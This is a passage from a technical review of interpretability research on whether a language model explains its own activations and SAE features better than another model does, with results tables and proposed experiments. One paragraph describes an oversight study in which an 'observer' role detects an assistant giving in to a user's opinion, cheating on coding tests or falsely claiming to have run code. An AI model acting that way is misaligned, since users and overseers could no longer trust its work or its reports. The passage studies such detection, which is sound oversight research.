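For example, Qwen processes "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers overwrite Qwen's activations at one token, across a block of nine layers, with an average taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives that average as a vector, together with the sentence, the token and the layers. It has to predict whether Qwen's answer changes and what the answer will be. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

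| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The target itself, without the vector | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, with the vector | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The target itself, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the vector lowers Qwen's score by 4.1 points, while replacing Qwen with Llama lowers the score by 9.9. Qwen therefore predicts its own behaviour better without the vector than Llama does with it. If Llama couldn't use the vector and learned to ignore it, the score should fall by only about four points, which leaves nearly six unexplained. A difference in general ability can't explain the rest, because each model explains itself better than the other does.

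The advantage more likely comes from the sentence, which the explainer also receives as input. A copy of Qwen tends to continue a sentence as Qwen would, mistakes included, so it can predict Qwen's unpatched answer well. This helps a lot in the test because about half the patches leave the answer unchanged.

Li and colleagues don't report a control in which Llama explains Qwen's features without the vector. If a vector that Llama can't read makes its explanations worse than no vector would, weak alignment could lower its score by more than four points.

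### Predictions that need no vector

In the other task, the explainer receives no vector at all. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer reads the same question and hint, and predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. (The hint for Llama was worded differently, so the two targets are not directly comparable.)

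Weak alignment cannot explain these gaps, because the explainer is not given a vector from another model. A copy of the target can work out what the target would say without the hint by answering the question itself, which is less reliable for a model with different knowledge. Matching the explainer to the target therefore has at least one benefit that translating vectors between models could not provide.

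This benefit does not appear in every study. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the same pair of models on a wider range of behaviour. They had Claude Opus look for odd responses to real user prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

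They used such experiments to build yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

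Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also failed to find it with hints in an earlier study. Alternatively, they suggest, a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it starts to use what it alone has access to, and this learning takes longer when the behaviour is more varied.

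The answer format may also be part of the reason. A yes-or-no answer leaves out what the target would say instead, which is where a copy should help most. In the hint task with Llama as the target, the self-explainer led by only 2.9 points on whether the answer would change, but by 7.5 on what the answer would be. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the lead was large on both questions when Qwen was the target.

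The most recent evidence favours self-explanation by a wide margin. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B learned a second role, the "observer", alongside its usual role as an assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant's conduct, such as whether it gave in to a user's opinion or tried to cheat on a coding test. It averaged 0.907 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, learned from the same data about Qwen and averaged 0.684 and 0.647. Again, no explainer received a vector from another model.

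The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of access to Qwen's internals, because the two larger models also did badly on a test that doesn't require it. This test asks whether Qwen falsely claimed to have run some code or to be human, which is usually clear from the conversation. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no special training for the task, scored 0.995 from the transcript alone. In the trial runs the paper lists, Inkling-Small never exceeded 0.63 and Nemotron never exceeded 0.60, so something must have gone wrong in their training or in the answer format. GLM-5.3 is a fairer comparison because it averaged 0.828 over all the tests, and the observer leads it by only about 0.08.

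### When explanations follow the model's own behaviour

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger case that a model has some special access to its own behaviour. In self-explanation training, the labels describe the model as it was at the start, but training changes the model, so the labels are partly out of date by the end. One would expect the model to repeat them anyway.

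Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions about hints while holding its behaviour close to the original. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\Vert\, p(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $e$ is the known answer to a question $q$ about the model's behaviour, $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ the model in training. The second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts. Some changes happened regardless. Where the new behaviour differed from the labels, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had never received a label for it. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the effect disappeared.

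The result also held when Qwen was trained on labels that described Llama. These labels agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's.

Two controls are especially relevant to the role of alignment. In the first, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the altered Qwen. Both models descend from the same weights, so their activations were probably very similar. The fresh copy was right 78.5% of the time, about ten points less than the altered model explaining itself, so close alignment was not enough to remove the gap.

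For the second, they overwrote activations at many layers and tokens and measured the effects on the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model seems to produce its explanation partly from the same internal states that produce its answer, which another model could not do however well it read a translated vector.

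Guo and colleagues call their account of the effect incomplete. In one experiment, the effect vanished when 40% or more of the labels were deliberately wrong, yet it persisted with Llama's labels, which disagreed with Qwen's even more often. Random errors may weaken the effect more than systematic differences between two models do. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single narrow task.

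These results come from predicting a model's behaviour, which is a different task from describing an SAE feature. An explainer describing a feature does not have to continue a passage or answer a question as the target would, so sharing the target's habits should help less. The feature scores support this, since Llama-3-8B did as well as the self-explainer even though the two models do not behave identically. Weak alignment is therefore a more plausible cause of poor feature descriptions than of poor predictions about behaviour.

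### Well-aligned activations that did not help

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) found a case in which well-aligned vectors were not useful to the model that received them, which suggests that alignment is not all that matters. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two models with the same tokenizer and general design. After they scaled all vectors to length one, the translated activations had an average cosine of 0.97 with the larger model's own, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

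They then gave both models the same 396 questions, each of which requires combining several facts from a passage, and inserted the smaller model's translated activations into layer 16 of the larger one. The table shows how often the larger model's reply contained the right answer.

| What the larger model received | Right answer present |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
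| Translated activations, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations only, at the natural length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations only, unscaled | 0.3% |

The small gain from adding translated activations is within the noise. Replacing the model's own activations with translated ones left it almost unable to answer. Part of the problem was that the unscaled vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped.

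Even a cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an error of almost a quarter of the vector's length. A shared average vector may also inflate the cosine, in which case the error could be as large as the part of the vector that differs between questions.

The result is limited evidence about explainers, because the larger model had no training in using translated vectors, whereas an explainer is fine-tuned to use them. The larger model had also read the full passage, so a smaller model's view of the same text had little to add, and its baseline was below 10%, which left little performance to improve. *Patchscopes* reported much better transfer between larger Pythia models, with vectors inserted at an early layer. Zhang and Xin do show that a high alignment score does not guarantee a usable vector.

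A perfect match doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 consult matched explainers while it predicted which edits would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.810 with an Activation Oracle and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they stated the causal connection for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

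### How to separate alignment from everything else

A decisive experiment would vary alignment while holding the explainer, its training data and its ability fixed. Rotations make this possible. Take Llama-3.1-8B as its own explainer, and rotate every feature vector before the explainer receives it. One way is to divide the 4,096 dimensions into 2,048 randomly oriented planes and turn each plane by the same angle $\theta$. Then for every vector

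$$\langle v,\ R_\theta v\rangle = \lVert v\rVert^2 \cos\theta$$

so researchers could set the cosine between the original and the rotated vector to exactly 1, 0.5 or 0 with angles of 0, 60 and 90 degrees. The rotation destroys no information. The explainer would also know just as much as before and learn from the same labels.

At 90 degrees, this explainer would start with as little alignment as Qwen. Researchers could then give it the same trainable projection and full fine-tuning that Qwen had. If it finished near Qwen's scores of 70.3 on held-out features and 21.1 on whole activations, a difference in layout would be enough to explain Qwen's shortfall. If it recovered to about 76 and 50, the shortfall would have to come from something that a rotation does not reproduce, perhaps Qwen's different knowledge or a difference in geometry that no linear map can undo.

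A less demanding test would address the rival interpretation of the 70B result. Researchers could multiply the fitted projection by a random rotation before training the explainer. The rotated projection would preserve the same information about the target's activations but no longer place them where the explainer's own activations lie. If the score on whole activations stayed near 33.8, the benefit would have come from starting with a well-formed matrix, and if it fell back towards 12.6, from alignment. Neither test needs new labels, and none of these studies included either one.

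## Whether a small explainer can describe a larger model's features

Cross-model explanation would be most useful if a small model could explain a large one. If Llama-3.1-70B had SAEs at all 80 layers, each with 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, there would be about 21 million features. Labelling them all would cost about $350,000 at the price Karvonen and colleagues paid to have a language model label features of Qwen3-8B. Supporters of matching would train another 70B model to write the descriptions. Supporters of translation expect a much smaller model to be good enough, while sceptics would worry that it guesses when it doesn't understand a feature.

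A small explainer could fail for four reasons. Converting a wide vector to a narrow one may destroy information, the small model may have no counterpart for some of the larger model's features, and the layers of the two models may not correspond. The small model may also have less knowledge and write worse descriptions. A better translator could at least partly solve the first three problems, but not the last.

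### Whether a narrower vector loses features

Take a target with three-dimensional activations and an explainer with two-dimensional ones, and suppose the projection simply drops the third coordinate:

$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Pi\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\Pi\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two features are perpendicular in the target, so they could respond to entirely different text. But the explainer receives the same vector for both, so it must give them the same description, however capable it is. Any linear projection from 8,192 dimensions to 4,096 sends at least 4,096 independent directions to zero, and features that differ only along those directions become identical to the explainer.

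This only matters if two features differ mainly along the lost directions, which is unlikely unless something singles those directions out. Suppose the entries of the projection are independent random numbers. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, projecting them to $k$ dimensions typically changes the cosine by about

$$\frac{1-c^2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For perpendicular directions and $k=4{,}096$, the typical shift is 1/64, or about 0.016. One layer of the 70B model would have about 262,000 features, and the largest shift among their 34 billion pairs should be only about 0.11. A small explainer's width alone therefore need not prevent it from telling features apart.

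Whole activations are harder because small errors add up. If 50 other features are active at the same strength as the one of interest, their overlaps with it cause a typical error of $\sqrt{50}\times 0.016$, or about 11% of its strength. A few very large coordinates would increase the error, which grows with the length of the rest of the vector.

A translator can also avoid the narrow step. The default adapter in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first maps an activation to eight vectors of the explainer's width. With Qwen3-4B as the explainer, these vectors hold 20,480 numbers in total, which would be enough even for an activation from the 70B model.

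The researchers also tested a version of their simpler adapter that compressed the activation to 1,024 numbers, a quarter of its original width. BERTScore was 0.345, compared with 0.353 for an adapter without compression, and widening the layer to 3,072 numbers did not lower the validation loss. Word overlap with the reference answers fell more (0.258, compared with 0.296), but the adapter without compression apparently also trained at higher learning rates. The test questions mostly concern the content of short passages, and answering them may require far fewer dimensions than distinguishing hundreds of thousands of features.

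### Features that the small model lacks

If two models' activations differ only by a rotation, one matrix corrects every feature. A few thousand labeled features can be enough to determine the matrix, which also works for features the explainer wasn't trained on. A feature that the explainer lacks is harder to repair because the explainer has no corresponding direction for the matrix to map it to.

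Suppose the large model has one feature for the word "stop" in general and another for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", while the small model has only the general one. A map fitted to predict the small model's activations would send both features to roughly the same direction, because nothing in the small model responds to the difference. The toy projection also loses the distinction, but here this happens even if the explainer's vectors have enough dimensions to represent it.

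To fix this, training would have to assign the second feature a new input vector and teach the explainer what that vector means. Labels for other features would help little. The explainer might therefore learn the missing features that have labels but still fail on the unlabeled ones, which are the ones people need it to explain.

The small model may be able to describe some features it lacks by combining concepts it already has. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe SAE features directly from their vectors. When they inserted the directions for river names and overflowing together, the description was "river overflow". Inserting the directions for love and coffee together gave "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they suggest that an adapter could express an unfamiliar feature as a mixture of familiar ones, though it would still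 have to learn the right mixture for each feature.

Nobody knows how many of a large model's features lack a counterpart in a small one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), the conference version of their stitching work, Chen, Merullo and colleagues conclude that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. Their models came from the same families, which is the most favourable case. Even so, the SAE they transferred lost much of its accuracy in the larger Gemma model. Part of that loss comes from the maps between the models, so it doesn't directly measure how many features are missing.

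### Layers that do not correspond

Large models usually have more layers as well as wider vectors, so a map between two models needs a rule for pairing layers. Meng and colleagues paired them by relative depth, using layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B and layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, which are all about a quarter of the way through. They did not test whether other pairs would work better.

A rough match may be enough for SAE features. One baseline in Li and colleagues' work labels a new feature by copying the label of the nearest training feature. Its judge score was higher when it searched all layers of Llama-3.1-8B (58.5) than when it searched only the new feature's layer (53.9). Similar directions in different layers therefore seem to have similar meanings fairly often. For activation differences, however, searching only the same layer was much better, with a simulator score of 28.6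 against 18.5 for all layers. These comparisons are all within one model, so they don't show how well layers match between models.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a separate adapter for each target layer, so it doesn't need to pair layers. This could become unwieldy for a large target. At 241 million parameters each, the adapters for an 80-layer target would total about 19 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the 4B explainer, although only one adapter would be in use at a time.

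### How much the explainer's ability matters

The limit with the clearest evidence is the explainer's own ability. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gave activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen3 models of four sizes.

| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

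The 8B model matches the 4B model on BERTScore and scores higher on ROUGE-L and two other measures of overlap with the reference answers. Scores improve most between the 0.6B and 4B models. Llama's BERTScore when explaining itself was 0.379, which is 0.010 higher than Qwen3-4B's and 0.056 higher than Qwen3-0.6B's. Most of the smallest model's disadvantage seems to come from its size, and relatively little from belonging to another model family.

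Size mattered most for questions about specific facts and least for classification by topic or tone. A small explainer's mistakes are also easiest to overlook on the factual questions. In one example, the target's input was a passage about Syria pulling its security forces out of several locations in Lebanon. The explainer, apparently Qwen3-4B explaining its own activations, described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. The region was right and the subject was related, but everything else was wrong.

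Qwen3-4B's scores did not fall when it explained the features of larger models. Its BERTScore was 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times its size. Its ROUGE-L scores followed the same order, at 0.266, 0.269 and 0.299.

This is encouraging, but the questions only cover what short passages say, so the small explainer does not have to recover anything that only a large model would represent. Yi-1.5-34B may also represent subtler things about a passage that Qwen3-4B could not recognise, and the test does not cover those. On questions about facts, Gemma-3-12B generally explained its own activations better than Qwen3-4B did, so some details were probably lost even in this test.

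### What a small explainer saves

Training Qwen3-4B to explain Gemma-3-12B took less than half as much computing as training Gemma-3-12B to explain itself by the same method.

| Training stage | Gemma-3-12B explains itself | Qwen3-4B explains Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing text | 7.1 GPU-hours per epoch | 2.7 GPU-hours per epoch |
| Answering questions | 26.5 GPU-hours per epoch | 11.6 GPU-hours per epoch |

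The researchers computed and stored the target's activations in advance, so the larger model did not have to stay in memory during training. The lowest validation loss rose from 1.600 to 1.659. That difference is hard to interpret because the loss is an average per token and the two explainers use different tokenizers.

The saving is smaller compared with other methods. Training the small explainer for one layer of one target would take about 160 GPU-hours if it ran for the maximum of 16 epochs in the first stage and 10 in the second, although it can stop early. Karvonen and colleagues trained a matched oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on faster chips. Anyone with enough hardware to run the target may therefore need no more resources to train a matched oracle than to train the small explainer.

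The stronger economic argument for a small explainer is that it needs less computing to run after training. The computing needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so a 4B explainer needs about a third as much as a 12B one and about an eighth as much as a 34B one. For someone describing millions of vectors, the savings could easily exceed the computing used to train the explainer.

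### Feature experiments with a larger explainer

The results so far concern activations from particular passages. In their main experiment on SAE features, Li and colleagues used the larger Llama-3.1-70B to explain Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment does not show how well a smaller explainer would do.

There seems to be no published test of a small explainer on the SAE features of a much larger model. The nearest case in the work of Li and colleagues, including the appendices to the December 2025 version, is Llama-3.1-8B explaining Gemma-2-9B. Llama did nine points worse than Gemma did at explaining itself, but the two models are almost the same size. The gap can't come from compressing wide vectors into narrower ones, because Llama's vectors are wider than Gemma's (4,096 numbers, compared with 3,584).

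*SAEExplainer* (2026) does not test whether a small explainer can describe a larger model's features. It covers targets as large as Gemma-2-27B, but its explainers are instruction-tuned variants of the targets, chosen so that the vectors would have the same width.

Meng and colleagues come closer, because they trained matched explainers of several sizes. They inserted a feature's vector at the layer it came from and fine-tuned only the later layers. Their score is the percentage of features whose new description agreed with Neuronpedia's label, according to a judge. The table compares the models at about a quarter of their depth, each trained on 12,000 labels. The early dictionary features in the last column are the ones the SAE's training prioritizes.

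| Model explaining itself | Features from the whole dictionary | Early dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 19.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.1 | 80.5 |

Each of these models explains features from its own SAE, yet the 1B model's explanations agree with the label for only one feature in five. Small models seem to be poor explainers even when they match their targets perfectly. However, the larger models' features might be easier to put into words, which complicates the comparison.

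The researchers also had the 27B explainer read features from the smaller models. They fitted an affine map $A(x)=Wx+b$ on ordinary text, using the same tokens in both models. A feature is a direction of change, so they needed to know how adding it would change the map's output:

$$A(h+v)-A(h)=Wv$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so the explainer receives $Wv$. This requires no labels for the smaller model's features. The table compares the 27B explainer with the smaller models' own explainers, which trained on 24,000 labels each. The second set of features passed a stricter check of label quality.

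| Target and explainer | Ordinary test features | Features with the best labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, explained by itself | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, explained by 27B | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, explained by itself | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, explained by 27B | 32.8 | 32.1 |

With 1,000 features in each set, the small gains for the 1B target could be due to chance, but the losses for the 4B target are less likely to be. The 27B explainer scored 52.3 on ordinary features of its own model, 34 points higher than on the 1B model's features. Either the map loses a lot of information even between models in the same family, or the 1B model's features are much harder to describe.

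If the map is at fault, results could be worse in the reverse direction, from the larger model to the smaller, because the map would also have to reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions. If the features are at fault, a 4B explainer might do better on the 27B model's clearer features than on its own features.

Meng and colleagues already have the models, SAEs and labels needed to test this. They could map the 27B model's features into the 4B explainer and compare its descriptions with the 27B model's own. As a control, they could have the same 4B model describe those features from text excerpts that activate them. If it described the features well from excerpts but badly from vectors, the problem would be the mapping or the 4B model's ability to read the vectors. If it did badly with both, its limited general ability would be the more likely cause.

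### Giving the explainer text instead of vectors

The older method of labelling features from text excerpts avoids the first three limits because the explainer never receives the target's vectors and only has to recognise what the excerpts have in common. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 using an explainer, GPT-4, that was much larger than the target, GPT-2, but the method doesn't require a larger explainer.

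Researchers now routinely use unrelated models to describe features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each described the same features and tested the other's descriptions. The explainer received up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The other model then predicted, from the description alone, whether the feature would be active on new excerpts. Some of the inactive excerpts were chosen because they activated a feature with a similar direction. These harder cases help catch descriptions that are too broad.

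The explainer's ability still matters. *FADE* (2025) reports that stronger explainers write better descriptions and that smaller models generally write worse ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did especially badly because it often failed to follow the required output format. Some of its failure may be due more to poor instruction-following than to an inability to identify the pattern, and a simpler format might help. Giving the explainer more excerpts improved the descriptions, so more evidence might make up for some lack of ability.

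Among more capable models, the effect of size is less clear. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares ways of writing feature descriptions and finds almost the same differences between them with GPT-4o as with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This supports using the cheaper model to compare methods, but it doesn't show that its descriptions are as good as GPT-4o's, because each model evaluated the descriptions it wrote.

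*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a better design for comparing explainers. It gives Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini the same ten excerpts for each feature and has Gemini Flash score both sets of descriptions. Gemini Flash could still give higher scores to descriptions in its own style. The paper concludes that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, so a comparison of explainer sizes means little unless the excerpts, prompts and scorer stay the same.

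Newer systems let the explainer do more than summarise excerpts. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 in several roles, including designing tests and reviewing explanations. It compares the results with those from Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5, to separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of a better model. A small explainer might also gain from checking its explanations against the target model's activations, though it would first have to design useful tests.

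Explaining features from text excerpts requires running the target on a large body of text, storing the strongest examples for each feature, and repeating the process for every new SAE. Meng and colleagues consider this a major disadvantage. Their explainer needs only a short prompt and the feature's vector, and it also worked on another SAE for the same layer without further training. But like other explainers trained on Neuronpedia's labels, it still depends on excerpts for its training data.

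Excerpts also limit what even an excellent explainer can discover. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels for Gemma-3-27B's features with sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the content. These features failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as on a reworded English sentence. They also failed to activate on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script, and their labels indicated neither problem.

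The pattern was the same for labels by Claude Sonnet and by the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite. The test's design partly explains this agreement, because the labels only determine which features are included, and the results hardly changed when Karne included every feature. However capable the explainer, its labels cannot describe a gap that the excerpts do not reveal. A model of any size trained on such labels to interpret vectors would probably leave out the same limits.
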